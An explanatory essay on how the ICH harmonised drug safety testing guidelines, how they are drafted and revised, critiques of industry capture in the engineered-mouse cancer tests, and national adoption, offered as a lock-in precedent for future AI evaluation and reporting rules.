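# International harmonisation of drug safety testing as a precedent for lock-in, and its lessons for AI evaluation and reporting rules

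## Drug safety testing, the founding of ICH and what lock-in means

The International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use (ICH) is an association in which drug regulators and industry groups agree on common technical guidelines for developing and testing medicines. The regulators and industry groups of the United States, the European Union and Japan founded it in 1990. Its guidelines include standards for the animal and laboratory tests that a new drug should go through before people take it. The guidelines are not binding in themselves, but regulators put them into effect under their own law, and companies that want to sell a drug in several countries generally follow them.

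Some of these guidelines stayed in force long after many of the specialists who used them had begun to doubt them. Governments and companies are now discussing common rules for AI evaluation (tests of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, used to judge its risks) and for reporting the results. A rule that many countries share may be hard to change later, and drug testing offers more than thirty years of experience with that difficulty.

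### How a drug reaches the market

The company developing a drug, which regulators call the sponsor, starts with nonclinical safety studies, done in animals, cells or computer models rather than in people. It typically gives several dose levels of the drug to one rodent and one non-rodent species, often rats and dogs, and pathologists then examine the animals' organs for damage. Other studies test for DNA damage and for effects on the heart, breathing, fertility and unborn offspring. The sponsor uses the results to work out a safe first dose for humans and a list of side effects for doctors to watch for.

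Clinical trials, which test the drug in people, come next if the regulator and an ethics committee allow them. Phase 1 trials usually enrol a few dozen healthy volunteers and mainly test how well the body tolerates the drug. In phase 2, several hundred patients take it while the sponsor looks for a useful effect and the right dose. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients. Animal studies continue during the clinical trials, because dosing people for six months requires longer animal studies than dosing them for a week. *International Conference on Harmonisation; Draft Guideline on the Timing of Nonclinical Studies* (1997), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), proposed international standards for the timing of these animal studies.

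At the end, the sponsor sends all the data to the regulator and applies for approval. The regulator's own toxicologists, doctors, chemists and statisticians review the file, often ask for more data, and approve or refuse the drug. Each regulator decides only for its own market.

Lee's *What Is Past Is Prologue* (2005), a legal study of drug harmonisation, cites an industry figure that of every 5,000 medicines tested for possible sale in the United States, five reach trials in people and one wins approval. It also cites an academic estimate that preclinical work takes 52 months and that approval comes about 90 months after the first human trial, for a total of nearly twelve years.

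### Why national requirements grew apart

Thalidomide was a sedative that companies sold in many countries from the late 1950s. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and thousands of children were born with severe limb defects before the makers withdrew it. *The History of Thalidomide* calls the drug's preclinical testing relatively superficial and contrasts it with the testing of meprobamate, a tranquilliser of the same period. Researchers fed meprobamate to rats in a 15-month study, mated the animals in the twelfth week and checked the newborns for abnormalities. So a company could test for effects on offspring if it chose to. That test may well have missed thalidomide's effects, though, since rats later proved much less sensitive to the drug than rabbits.

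In response, the US Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendment in 1962, which required manufacturers to prove a drug safe and effective in adequate, well-controlled investigations before they could sell it. Other countries built up their own controls during the 1960s and 1970s, which Clinical Leader (2015), a trade publication, attributes to thalidomide and similar tragedies. The authorities all wanted safe medicines that work, but each had its own law, toxicologists and idea of a sufficient test. For example, before a first trial in people, American and European regulators accepted studies in which rodents received repeated doses for two weeks, while Japan required four weeks.

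A sponsor cannot extend a finished two-week study to four weeks, so even a small difference like that means buying new animals and starting again. Companies also had to repeat trials in people. Lee notes that the FDA first allowed approval on foreign clinical data alone in 1985, so until then a company with a complete set of European trials still had to run American ones.

The cost of this repetition is hard to estimate. Lee collects estimates of the full cost of bringing one drug to market around 2000, which range from about $110 million (Public Citizen, a consumer group) through $500 million (the US industry association) to $802 million (a group of academic economists). These figures cover all of development, so they give only an upper limit on the cost of duplication. Delay also cost companies revenue. A company often holds its patent before it applies for approval, so every extra month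 of testing shortens the period in which it can sell the drug without competitors. Repeated studies also used up animals and exposed volunteers to an experimental drug to obtain results that already existed.

### From a Brussels meeting to a Swiss association

Europe tried harmonisation first, among its own member states, during the 1980s. Fernand Sauer, who led the European Commission's small pharmaceutical team, describes how the effort grew to include the United States and Japan in his preface to van der Laan and DeGeorge's *Global Approach in Safety Testing* (2013). Trade talks with the two countries were producing few tangible results, so Sauer began taking the chairs of Europe's scientific working parties to meet their foreign counterparts. He argued for a three-way effort at a world conference of drug regulators in Tokyo in 1986, and his American and Japanese colleagues agreed at the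 next one, in Paris in 1989.

The same book's editors instead start the story in 1988, when a Commission delegation visited Japan with European drug companies. The visitors identified differing technical requirements as an obstacle to cooperation, and industry argued that narrowing the differences would make new drugs cheaper to develop. Lee goes further and treats the industry's concerns as the main force behind harmonisation. Sauer says that regulators controlled the agenda from the beginning and companies had a consultative role. This is a founder's view, but the accounts are compatible, because companies can supply most of the motive for a project in which regulators keep the final decision.

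The first steering committee met in Brussels in April 1990, with Sauer in the chair and the European industry federation as host, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Its six parties were the European Commission, the FDA, the Japanese health ministry, and an association of research-based drug companies from each of the three regions. The World Health Organization, Canada and the European Free Trade Association had observer status, and the international federation of drug manufacturers provided the secretariat. The committee settled on four objectives: to hold a scientific dialogue about the differences in requirements, to find areas where the regions could accept each other's research results without loss of safety, to recommend practical ways to harmonise further, and to reduce what Sauer calls the unethical repetition of tests in animals and humans.

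The three regulators pledged to put the results through their own procedures, but nobody signed a treaty. Sauer stresses that ICH has no authority to impose requirements on anyone, and adds that any regulator can block the process at any stage.

The work still went quickly. The committee chose 11 initial topics and invited more than 1,000 experts to a public conference in Brussels in November 1991. By the end of the decade the parties had produced nearly 30 guidelines, according to ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication*. After 2000, Sauer writes, the effort shifted towards maintaining and spreading the existing guidelines, although the parties revised several of the safety guidelines from 2006 onwards.

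For its first 25 years, ICH was a conference with no legal existence of its own. On 23 October 2015 it became a non-profit association under Swiss law, changed "Conference" in its name to "Council", and made an Assembly of all members responsible for its main decisions. The reform was also meant to attract members from the rest of the world. *ICH Looks to Global Expansion* (Brennan, 2016) reported particular interest in China, by then a global centre of drug manufacturing, and by 2018 China's regulator had a seat on the management committee. Regulators that want to join must show that they already apply some of the guidelines. Observers may attend meetings but cannot vote.

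In 2015 ICH had 8 members and 2 observers. By June 2021 it had 18 members and 33 observers, and together their economies held about two thirds of the world's population. In June 2026 it had 25 members and 43 observers, according to *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026) by Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator. The members include industry associations as well as authorities. The Assembly met again in Prague in mid-November 2026. It adopted a revised guideline there on stability testing, which shows how long a drug keeps its quality in storage, according to RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon*.

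### What the guidelines cover

ICH sorts its guidelines into four families. Quality guidelines (Q) cover manufacture, purity and storage. Safety guidelines (S) cover nonclinical studies, efficacy guidelines (E) cover the design, conduct and reporting of trials in people, and multidisciplinary guidelines (M) cover topics that span the other three, such as the format of an application. In 2021 there were 67 guidelines: 24 on quality, 21 on efficacy, 15 on safety and 7 multidisciplinary. An expert working group of specialists from regulators and industry drafts each guideline, which becomes final at Step 4 of the ICH process. Members are then expected to put it into effect in their own jurisdictions.

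The safety family is the one that matters most here. Its subjects are these:

- S1: when and how to test whether a drug causes cancer, including the two-year rat study, which doses rats for most of their lives.
- S2: tests for damage to genes and chromosomes.
- S3: measuring how much of the drug actually reaches the blood and tissues of the test animals.
- S4: the length of long-term toxicity studies, six months in rodents and nine in other species.
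- S5: effects on fertility, pregnancy and offspring.
- S6: drugs made by biotechnology, such as antibodies, many of which have no effect in the usual test species.
- S7: safety pharmacology, the study of a drug's effects on vital functions, with a separate part (S7B) on heart rhythm.
- S8: unintended effects on the immune system.
- S9: cancer drugs, where patients with advanced disease have less time to wait for long studies.
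- S10: reactions that light sets off in skin or eyes after a patient takes the drug.
- S11: additional studies for medicines meant for children.
- S12: where a gene therapy travels in the body.

In practice, the multidisciplinary guideline M3 belongs with these. It sets out which nonclinical studies a sponsor should finish before each stage of human trials.

### What lock-in means

Economists speak of lock-in when people go on using a technology because switching would cost them too much, whatever its merits. The layout of the typewriter keyboard is the stock example. The same idea applies to rules. A rule is locked in if it persists because departing from it alone is costly, even after most of those who use it judge an alternative better. That definition contains three conditions, and a real case can fail any of them:

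1. A company or regulator that departs from the rule alone pays a substantial price.
2. The rule outlasts a broad judgement that something else is better.
3. Changing the rule requires several actors to move together.

The benefits of harmonisation also discourage sponsors and regulators from departing from the guidelines alone. Toshiyoshi Tominaga, a former vice-chair of the ICH Assembly, notes in the anniversary publication that a single set of data produced under the guidelines can win a drug approval from several authorities. A sponsor that replaces an expected test with a newer one risks losing that advantage unless every authority it applies to accepts the replacement. A regulator that insists on a new test of its own brings back the duplication that the founders set out to end.

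By Sauer's description, any regulator can block a change to the common text. But each regulator is also sovereign and could accept a different test at home without asking anyone, so the veto alone doesn't settle whether regulators need to move together. That condition has to be checked in practice, by looking at whether sponsors could use one regulator's permission while the others kept the old rule.

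Both of these conditions will probably hold for any successful ICH guideline, including the excellent ones, because a standard that many countries share is almost by definition hard for any one of them to leave. Lock-in differs from ordinary success because it also requires a broad judgement against the rule, which is the hardest condition to establish. Companies have an interest in cheaper tests, while regulators have an interest in keeping any test whose absence could later look like negligence. Agreement between the two groups is therefore better evidence against a rule than the opinion of either, and a published comparison of the old and new methods is better still. The years between such agreement and the change of rule, minus the time that careful drafting and consultation would take anyway, give a rough measure of how strong the lock-in was.

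A rule can also last because it works. One way to tell whether regulators and companies are locked in is to ask whether they would drop the rule if they could all switch on the same day, at no cost. If they would keep it, its age is no argument against it. In some cases they could not say, because nobody has yet shown that the alternative protects patients equally well. Somebody then has to do the experiments, and coordination would not help much.

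Japan's four-week requirement was a case of this last kind. Japanese regulators thought that two weeks of dosing was too short to reveal damage to the male reproductive organs. Toxicologists from the health ministry and the Japanese industry association tested this with 24 substances, which covered most of the known classes of testicular poison, by comparing two-week and four-week studies in rats. For most of the substances, organ weights and routine pathology showed the damage after two weeks. When a detailed analysis of sperm was added, the shorter study did as well as the longer one. ICH had adopted M3 in July 1997. The November 2000 version, ICH (2000), followed the Japanese results and reduced Japan's requirement to two weeks. Sponsors had paid for the extra testing for years, and ending it took agreement among three regulators, but they changed the rule fairly soon after the evidence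 against it appeared.

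## How an ICH guideline is written and revised, and industry's part in it

ICH could end Japan's four-week requirement only after its six founding parties agreed. A change now needs the consent of many more people. According to the FDA's *Procedure for Review and Clearance of ICH Guidelines* (2024), a manual for the agency's staff, more than 700 technical experts contribute to ICH's work, in 30 or more working groups at any one time.

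### Choosing the topic

ICH takes proposals for new topics once a year. The Management Committee, where regulators and industry associations jointly oversee ICH's operations, sets the criteria in the autumn, and proposals are usually due in early December. Proposers brief a subcommittee in January. The Management Committee's parties then rank the proposals, consider whether enough experts are free to do the work, and agree on recommendations in March. The Assembly decides in the spring.

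Industry has a say in all of this. The three founding industry associations hold permanent seats on the Management Committee. *ICH Reform* (Lindström-Gommers, 2016), by the Assembly's chair at the time, sets out rules that allow the Assembly to elect up to two more. Companies therefore help decide which subjects ICH takes up, and so which old guidelines it leaves alone.

Once the Assembly has approved a topic and a short outline, an informal working group takes about 60 days to write a concept paper that describes the problem, lists the issues to resolve and gives a timetable. Everyone in the group has to agree on the paper, and the Management Committee has to approve it. The paper also fixes the guideline's scope, so a party that wants to keep an existing test can argue at this early stage that the new project should leave it unchanged.

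ICH plans to change how it picks guideline topics. Swissmedic reported that in June 2026 the Assembly approved a new strategic vision and heard about progress on a multi-year roadmap for guidelines, which will include a revised selection process. Swissmedic did not say who would choose topics under the new process. The roadmap might help with old guidelines, because members could schedule revisions well before they become urgent.

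### From first draft to adoption

At Step 1, an expert working group writes the draft. The founding regulators must appoint experts and may send two each. Other parties can generally send one but don't have to. A rapporteur leads the drafting and usually comes from the party that proposed the topic, which can be an industry association. EFPIA, the European association, had two rapporteurs in September 2024 and more than 60 experts in the working groups. IFPMA's *How we are contributing to global pharmaceutical standards* (2024) reports over 40 more experts and alternates from IFPMA, the global industry federation, which has no vote in the Assembly.

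A regulatory chair works with the rapporteur and keeps the group to its timetable. If the rapporteur comes from industry, the chair can call a meeting of the regulators without the companies. If the group cannot agree, the chair takes the dispute to the Management Committee.

When the group agrees, each party's topic lead signs the draft on behalf of the whole organisation. Industry's leads sign too, so an association can hold up a draft by refusing. The FDA's lead signs only after colleagues from every affected office have cleared the text, with a final two-week check for major objections. Those colleagues have to object early, because once all the parties have signed, a substantive change requires everyone to sign again.

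Step 2 has two parts. The whole Assembly, including its industry members, adopts the draft, and then the regulators endorse it separately.

The stability guideline, Q1, shows how long this takes. ICH released the first version, Q1A, in 1993, as one of its earliest guidelines (RAPS, *Convergence*). The text in use by 2020 dated from 2003. ICH named stability testing a top priority in November 2020 and went on to produce a draft about five times as long as the old text (Eglovitch, *ICH releases overhauled stability guideline for consultation*, 2025). Members endorsed the draft on 11 April 2025. It merged the separate stability guidelines, Q1A to Q1F and Q5C, into one and also covered gene and cell therapies (ICH, *Stability Testing of Drug Substances and Drug Products*, 2025).

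Step 3 is public consultation, which each regulator runs under its own procedures. ICH released the Q1 draft on 17 April 2025, but the FDA published its notice asking for comments on 24 June, with a deadline of 25 August (Federal Register, 2025). Companies used the consultation to ask which products the guideline covered and when they should test drugs still in development (Eglovitch, 2025, *Industry wants clarity on scope of ICH stability testing guideline*).

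Anyone can comment on a draft, but ISPE's *ICH Quality Guidelines* explains that most comments from industry arrive through associations. Companies therefore get a second chance to influence a text that their associations helped to write. Patients and doctors have no permanent place in the groups that write the guidelines. For the revision of E6, the guideline on good clinical practice, ICH promised to involve outsiders from the start, and the EMA held a workshop for patients, consumers and health professionals.

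The working group then goes through the comments, rewrites the draft and signs it again. It is less clear whether industry can block a text at this step. In the FDA's description of Step 3, every party's topic lead signs, but the overview chart in the same manual mentions only the regulators' leads. According to a Taiwan government report, the whole working group signed the rewritten draft of Q13, a guideline on making drugs in a continuous process instead of in batches.

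At Step 4 only the regulators decide, by consensus if possible. If consensus fails, they can vote, with one vote each, and industry members have no vote on adopting a final guideline, as Lindström-Gommers explains. The Assembly adopted Q1 at its November 2026 meeting, and ICH published the final text on 26 November with several changes from the draft, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing*. That was 19 months after the draft and six years after ICH made the subject a priority. Q13 went faster, although its group, which began work in 2018 and planned to finish in three years, took four, partly because of the pandemic.

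Neither guideline involved a long fight over whether to keep a test, so four to six years is a reasonable guess at how long ICH needs for a large piece of work even when nobody is defending the old rule. A delay has to be much longer than that to count as evidence of lock-in.

At Step 5, each regulator puts the guideline into effect in its own jurisdiction. The FDA reissues it as its own guidance and may make only minor edits, such as changing British spellings to American ones.

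Sauer's remark that any regulator can block the process is closer to ICH's practice than to its current rules, under which the other regulators could outvote an objector. They would gain little by doing so, because the guidelines are not binding and a common standard would save companies very little work if the United States or the European Union ignored it.

### Smaller changes

ICH can change a guideline without rewriting all of it. A RAPS handbook chapter divides the work into four procedures: a formal procedure for new topics and separate procedures for revisions, questions and answers, and maintenance.

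A full revision follows the same five steps as a new guideline and suits a text whose content is out of date, such as Q1. ICH can also keep the old text and add new material in an addendum. This takes less redrafting, but the form of agreement is no weaker. RAPS's *ICH updates after Singapore assembly meeting* reported that the Assembly adopted E9(R1), an addendum on statistics in clinical trials, at Step 4 alongside two full guidelines.

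Questions and answers explain how to apply an existing guideline. If the answers add little that is new, they can skip public consultation, but members must still adopt them at Step 4, which they can do by correspondence. In April 2018 members approved questions and answers on S9, the guideline for cancer drugs, in this way, according to an ICH statement that Jiho reproduced. Even this route can be delayed. ICH had expected to finish the S9 answers by June 2017, according to RAPS's *ICH offers updates on new members*. Maintenance is for routine updates, such as a new safety limit for a solvent left over from manufacturing.

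The smaller routes save drafting and sometimes consultation, but none of them lets one regulator change the common text alone. Their main advantage is political, because parties who would never agree to delete a test may agree on when a company can skip it. ICH later used an addendum for the two-year rat study, and questions and answers for its guidance on heart rhythm.

### The charge that industry captured the process

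Regulatory capture means that an agency drifts towards serving the industry it oversees instead of the public it is supposed to protect. The sociologist John Abraham and different co-authors accused ICH of this in papers published between 2002 and 2012.

In *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development* (2002), Abraham and Reed examined toxicology standards and concluded that regulators and companies had used talk of innovation to justify "lowering and loosening" them. They found no scientific basis for ICH's promise of faster development with no loss of safety, and thought it highly implausible that weaker testing would benefit patients.

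One of these standards covered long-term toxicity studies, in which animals receive a drug for months so that slow damage has time to appear. ICH's regulators agreed early on to cut the rodent study from twelve months to six, which lowered the requirement for any authority that had been asking for twelve. For dogs and other non-rodents, American regulators had wanted twelve months and European ones accepted six. After experts compared cases in which companies had run studies of both lengths, guideline S4 settled on nine months in 1998, though Europe could go on accepting six. S4 therefore relaxed the American standard for non-rodents without tightening the European one. Whether this reduced safety depends on how often serious damage first appears after the shorter study has ended. The change in length alone can't show that, and the same is true of Japan's cut from four weeks to two.

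In *Reshaping the carcinogenic risk assessment of medicines*, Abraham and Reed (2003) used documents and interviews to study cancer testing. They concluded that ICH was speeding up drug development at the expense of safety, and that it might be turning individual regulators' permissive habits into official science. They also complained that many expert advisers had accepted ICH's conclusions uncritically, although the change in testing could affect half a billion patients.

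*Science, politics, and health in the brave new world* (Abraham and Ballinger, 2012) gives the most detailed case. It follows what happened to the cancer tests after ICH changed the rule, and draws on interviews with 53 people in Europe and the United States: 15 from industry, 9 government regulators, 16 research scientists and 13 from other groups.

### The engineered-mouse tests

Until the 1990s, companies normally tested whether a drug caused cancer by giving it to rats and mice for 18 to 24 months each. These long studies matter most for drugs that cause cancer without damaging DNA directly, because quick laboratory tests for DNA damage miss them. Abraham and Ballinger point out that regulators in North America, Western Europe and Japan had all required these studies since the late 1970s. ICH was deciding whether to require less testing, since there was no difference between regions to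 remove.

The industry and the European regulators wanted to drop the mouse study, arguing that tumours in mice told them little about the risk to people and rarely affected a decision. The FDA refused because it considered a substance that causes tumours in two species the most likely to be dangerous to a third. In 1997 the parties agreed on a compromise that let a company run one long study, normally in rats, and replace the long mouse study with a six-month test in genetically engineered mice.

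Cancer usually develops in several stages, and the engineered mice start with one of the early stages already complete. Scientists have either added a gene that promotes cancer or removed one that suppresses it. A carcinogen should then produce tumours within months, because it only has to cause the later stages. Of the three main types of mouse that ICH named, tgAC and rasH2 have an added gene and p53 has one removed.

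This was a reasonable hypothesis, but when ICH approved the tests, nobody had checked whether they could reliably identify carcinogens, as some of ICH's experts acknowledged. They were checked afterwards, in a $35 million programme in 55 laboratories under an industry-funded institute. About thirty companies, most of them drug makers, provided the core funding. Some subcommittees included academics and regulators, but all nine members of the steering committee came from industry. The programme did not consult the International Agency for Research on Cancer, the World Health Organization body that classifies carcinogens. One of the programme's leading figures told the interviewers that the agency was "political".

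The programme tested 21 substances, only six of which were known to cause cancer in humans. Abraham and Ballinger think this choice reflected the companies' priorities. Companies worry about false positives, which can stop a harmless drug, while patients have more to fear from false negatives. A former senior FDA scientist told them that regulators would have picked different substances but accepted the selection.

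The laboratories ran 32 tests on the six human carcinogens. The results were correct in 17 (53%), wrong in 9 and unclear in 6. The tests were much more accurate for substances that do not cause cancer in people, with correct results for 82% of those that cause it in rodents and all of those that do not. Britain's expert committee on carcinogenicity concluded that none of the mouse types could replace the long mouse study, but the FDA and the EMA continued to accept them.

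Switching to the short test saved companies roughly $750,000 per drug, and Abraham and Ballinger's interviewees thought finishing earlier could be worth far more, up to a billion dollars in extra sales under patent for a very successful medicine. Even so, by 2003 only a quarter of the mouse studies companies proposed to the FDA used engineered mice. One industry scientist explained that after thirty years of practice, companies knew how to argue that a liver tumour in an ordinary mouse was irrelevant to humans, but they had no such argument ready for a tumour in a p53 mouse.

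The p53 test was very rarely positive. By the mid-2000s it had been negative for all five drugs submitted to the EMA with p53 results, and for 16 of the 17 submitted to the FDA. Most of those 16 drugs had tested positive both for DNA damage and in the long rat study. Regulators began to suspect that the test was missing carcinogens. They recommended using 25 animals of each sex at each dose instead of 15, and scientists proposed running the test for nine months.

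Larger groups make it easier to detect whether a drug causes tumours. Suppose a drug gives a tumour to one treated mouse in ten. A group of 15 has a 79% chance of containing at least one such tumour, and a group of 25 has a 93% chance. A single tumour is rarely enough for a statistically significant result, so the real chance of detecting the drug's effect is lower in both cases. The traditional long study used groups of 50.

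### How regulators and toxicologists answer

Officials and companies usually describe the same events as learning. In their account, which Abraham and Ballinger report but reject, regulators and industry tried a promising method together, found its weaknesses through use and tightened the rules. Capture theorists also expect regulators to tighten the rules once their reputation is in danger, so the tightening is consistent with both learning and capture.

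Abraham and Ballinger rely on the timing. The weak results on human carcinogens were available at the end of the validation programme, and the British committee had drawn its negative conclusion by 2003, yet the larger agencies waited until the run of negative p53 results had become embarrassing. This is good evidence that the agencies were too relaxed, but weaker evidence about their motives, because by 2003 the FDA had reviewed only 24 completed tests and the EMA only eight, which was little experience to justify reversing an international agreement. Abraham and Ballinger also interviewed only nine of the 19 regulators they approached, and only two of the nine in the European Union outside Britain. Their claim that European regulators were more captured than American ones therefore depends heavily on documents and on what other people said about those regulators.

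Toxicologists who favoured dropping the mouse study also argued on scientific grounds that if rodents develop tumours from many substances that are harmless to people, a second long rodent study adds false alarms as well as real warnings. The validation results give this some support, because most of the substances that cause tumours in ordinary rodents but are harmless to people did not test positive in the engineered mice.

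The figure of 17 correct results in 32 is also uncertain. It comes from six substances, several of them tested in more than one kind of mouse, so the results are not independent. Even if they were, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. More importantly, ICH's rule kept the long rat study and the tests for DNA damage, and ICH never proposed to rely on the mice alone. Scientists at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences found that engineered mice by themselves missed significantly more known or probable human carcinogens than the two long studies did, but that adding a long rat study improved the results. Abraham and Ballinger mention this improvement in only half a sentence, although ICH had adopted that combination.

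The negative p53 results are ambiguous for a similar reason. When a drug causes tumours in rats but not in p53 mice, one of the two tests is misleading about people, and nobody knows which. The critics treat the rat result as a warning that regulators should have heeded, but many toxicologists also doubt that rat tumours predict human cancer. Cancers develop so slowly that clinical trials are far too short to reveal them, and observing patients would settle the matter only after decades. So it is not very reassuring that the critics have not named a drug that harmed people because of the new rule.

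On the evidence, industry had too much control over the validation. The companies paid for it, ran it and chose substances that addressed their own worry more thoroughly than the public's, and regulators who could have insisted on a better design did not. This is true whether or not anyone meant to serve commercial interests. Abraham and Ballinger show that regulators accepted the full post-1997 set of tests before they had good reason to believe it protected patients as well as the old one, but do not establish that it protects them less well. The broader charge from 2002, that ICH lowered standards in general, is harder to judge, because shorter and fewer tests lower a standard only if the omitted testing would have revealed something.

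The ICH reform of 2015 answered part of the complaint. Lindström-Gommers lists among its aims a clearer separation between the regulators who decide and the companies they regulate, less dependence on industry money, and more openness. RAPS's *ICH looks to increase transparency* complained that ICH released no minutes, transcripts or webcasts of its meetings. But the FDA and other regulators already had enough power to refuse in the 1990s, and the FDA used it to keep some form of mouse test. The problems arose later, in the laboratories, and rules about who votes in the Assembly do not determine who designs and pays for the experiments.

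### When a contested standard is hard to undo

Before the 1997 compromise, the FDA could keep the long mouse study by withholding its consent. Afterwards, a regulator that wanted to restore the requirement in the common text had to put the topic on ICH's agenda, get the question into a concept paper and persuade the other parties to sign, including the industry associations in the working group. A regulator could still require the long study in its own jurisdiction, but it would be asking companies for a study that others had agreed to do without.

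The consensus rule makes the existing text hard to change, whether the test it sets is strict or lenient. This makes the rule a poor fit for a standard that regulators adopt before the evidence is available. If they later find they were wrong, they need the same broad agreement to reverse it, and by then some of the parties have built their development plans around the cheaper test.

The engineered-mouse case was not full lock-in, because specialists kept disagreeing about the new rule and never broadly rejected it. Regulators could also make some corrections without reopening the guideline. They asked for larger groups of animals and restricted the tgAC mouse to products for the skin. These corrections changed how companies ran the short test, but companies could still use it in place of the long one.

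The evidence for comparing the long and short mouse studies can also run out. Researchers need drugs that have been through both to find out what the long study would have caught. In 2003, three quarters of proposed mouse studies were still traditional long ones, so results for comparison kept coming in. As more companies choose the short test, fewer of these results are produced, and it becomes harder to make the case for returning to the long study, even if that case is right.

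## How national regulators came to adopt the guidelines

After ICH adopts a final guideline at Step 4, each regulator has to publish it at home as advice on how to satisfy existing law. The adoption itself does not change any country's law. Drug laws require, in fairly general terms, that a company show its product is safe, and a guideline describes the studies that the regulator will normally accept as evidence of this. A company may try to satisfy the law another way, but it then has to persuade the regulator that its approach is good enough.

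### What "non-binding" means in the founding regions

In the United States, the FDA announces its own edition of each guideline in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, under a regulation from 2000 on guidance documents. According to FDA's *Good guidance practices* (2019), guidance binds neither the public nor the agency. A company may choose a different approach if it complies with the statutes and regulations, and the FDA offers to discuss the alternative beforehand. ICH drafts may contain words such as "must" and "required", but the FDA's final version may use them only to describe a legal requirement. A company that thinks an FDA employee has treated guidance as binding can complain to the employee's supervisor and, if that fails, to an ombudsman.

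FDA staff have less freedom than companies to depart from guidance. They may do so only with a justification and a supervisor's agreement. A reviewer who follows the guidance needs neither, so a cautious reviewer has a reason to prefer the usual study even where the law would allow something else.

In the European Union, an ICH text goes to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) committee for human medicines after Step 4. Once the committee adopts it, it replaces any existing European guideline on the same subject, and it normally comes into operation six months later. The EMA's *Procedure for European Union Guidelines and Related Documents* (2009) classes guidelines as "soft law" with a "quasi-binding" character. Applicants "shall take into account" the scientific guidelines when they assemble an application, but they can take another approach if they justify it. The justification has to be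 scientific, and if the assessors accept it they may begin to update the guideline, according to EUPATI's patient guide, *Medicines regulation in Europe*. Europe could not change the common text of an ICH guideline by itself, however. EU legislation takes precedence over any guideline, as the EMA pointed out when it adopted Q12, on managing changes to a drug after approval (Brennan, 2020, *EMA Explains Unique Implementation of ICH Q12 Guideline*).

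Japan's health ministry issues ICH texts as numbered notifications. In July 2014 it announced that M7, on impurities that can damage DNA, had reached Step 4, and Pharma Japan's *ICH M7 Guideline Reaches Step 4; MHLW to Issue Notification* (2014) reported that a notification would follow. Notifications are not legislation and cannot add to the duties in the drug law. In practice, though, reviewers treat them as binding, and an application that departs from one without adequate justification is unlikely to succeed. This description comes from rapath's *Key MHLW Notifications Index*, an unofficial guide mainly about medical devices, so it is weak evidence about drugs. It is, however, close to what the EMA says of its own guidelines.

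A company that departs from the guidelines must therefore explain why. For example, a company that wanted to give a drug to dogs for six months, instead of the nine in guideline S4, would have to explain why the shorter study would reveal the same damage. It wouldn't have to defend the study's length if it ran the full nine months.

### Adoption without a vote

Regulators outside the founding regions began to use the guidelines long before they had any say in them. Australia's regulator, the TGA, for example, announced that it had adopted S7A in a notice titled *ICH topic S 7A Safety pharmacology studies for human pharmaceuticals*. The notice's reference number, CPMP/ICH/539/00, comes from the EMA's committee for human medicines, formerly called the CPMP, so Australia adopted the edition that Europe had already issued.

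Australia was an ICH observer in 2016 and was still one in 2021, with no vote and no automatic right to appoint experts to a working group. Observers also have no duties, as Lindström-Gommers notes, so ICH could not have obliged Australia to apply S7A or any other guideline.

ICH let outsiders in slowly. It set up a group for cooperation with other regions in 1999 and allowed regional bodies to observe its working groups from 2004. Regulators from outside ICH first served as experts in the drafting groups in 2011, according to ICH. Even Canada and Switzerland, observers from the start, did not get seats on the steering committee until 2014.

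The 2015 reform opened full membership to other regulators. Brazil and South Korea were the first to join, in November 2016, according to Swissmedic's *ICH Assembly in Osaka, Japan, 5 to 10 November 2016* (2016). Singapore, an observer since 2007, followed a year later, and China had joined by June 2018. The latest regulators to join were those of Nigeria and South Africa, in November 2025, according to RQA's *International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) Assembly Welcomes New Members and Observers* (2025).

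These regulators joined after most of the guidelines had been written. Lindström-Gommers counted 14 safety guidelines in October 2016, a month before Brazil and South Korea became members, and the count had risen by only one by 2021. The new members can vote on revisions and new topics, but they adopted nearly all the animal testing rules as already written.

A guideline can also become more binding when other countries adopt it. Swissmedic's *ICH Assembly in Kobe, Japan, 2 to 7 June 2018* (2018) explains, in connection with the electronic format for applications, that Switzerland treats a guideline as applicable once it is on the ICH website. Egypt has gone further with the quality guidelines, which its regulator adopted as binding technical references in the Egyptian Drug Authority's *Adoption of The International Council for Harmonizations (ICH); Quality Guidelines* (2026). A manufacturer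 in Cairo may therefore have less room to depart from an ICH guideline than one in New Jersey, although ICH's founders wrote it as advice.

### What a new member has to apply

A regulator that wants to join must have attended at least three ICH meetings in the previous two years and have appointed experts to working groups. ICH also sorts the guidelines into three tiers, by how soon the regulator has to apply them:

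- Tier 1, which a regulator must apply before it joins: Q1 on stability testing, Q7 on the manufacture of active ingredients, and E6 on good clinical practice.
- Tier 2, for which a new member must submit a plan with milestones and put the guidelines into effect within five years: E2A, E2B and E2D on reporting side effects, M1 on a shared dictionary of medical terms, and M4 on the Common Technical Document, the standard format for an application.
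- Tier 3, which is everything else. ICH expects members to apply these "as soon as possible" but sets no date.

All of ICH's safety guidelines are in Tier 3, as is M3, which covers the timing of animal studies. A regulator can join ICH without having adopted any of the rules on animal testing, and it faces no deadline for adopting them afterwards, although members are generally expected to apply all the guidelines eventually. The entry conditions therefore cannot have forced any regulator to adopt the safety guidelines, so most of the explanation for their spread must lie elsewhere.

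The first two tiers cover what a regulator needs to work with foreign files and factories: sound manufacturing, trustworthy trials, a common format and a common way to report harm. With these in place, its staff can read the same application as the FDA's staff, including the animal studies the sponsor has already run to ICH's specifications.

### What the surveys measured

Companies wanted to know whether regulators that claimed to follow the guidelines really did. In 2017 the three founding industry associations surveyed their members in a pilot run through the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, a British research group owned by the data company Clarivate. ICH then hired the centre to question regulators as well as companies, with surveys published in 2019, 2021 and 2024.

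In the surveys, a regulator has implemented a guideline if it declares the process complete, usually after publishing the text. Implementation is adequate if the regulator changed nothing, or made only justified changes that do not increase the regulatory burden. Adherence means that the regulator consistently applies the guideline in its daily work. By these definitions, a regulator that added its own safety test would risk a worse mark even if the test protected patients.

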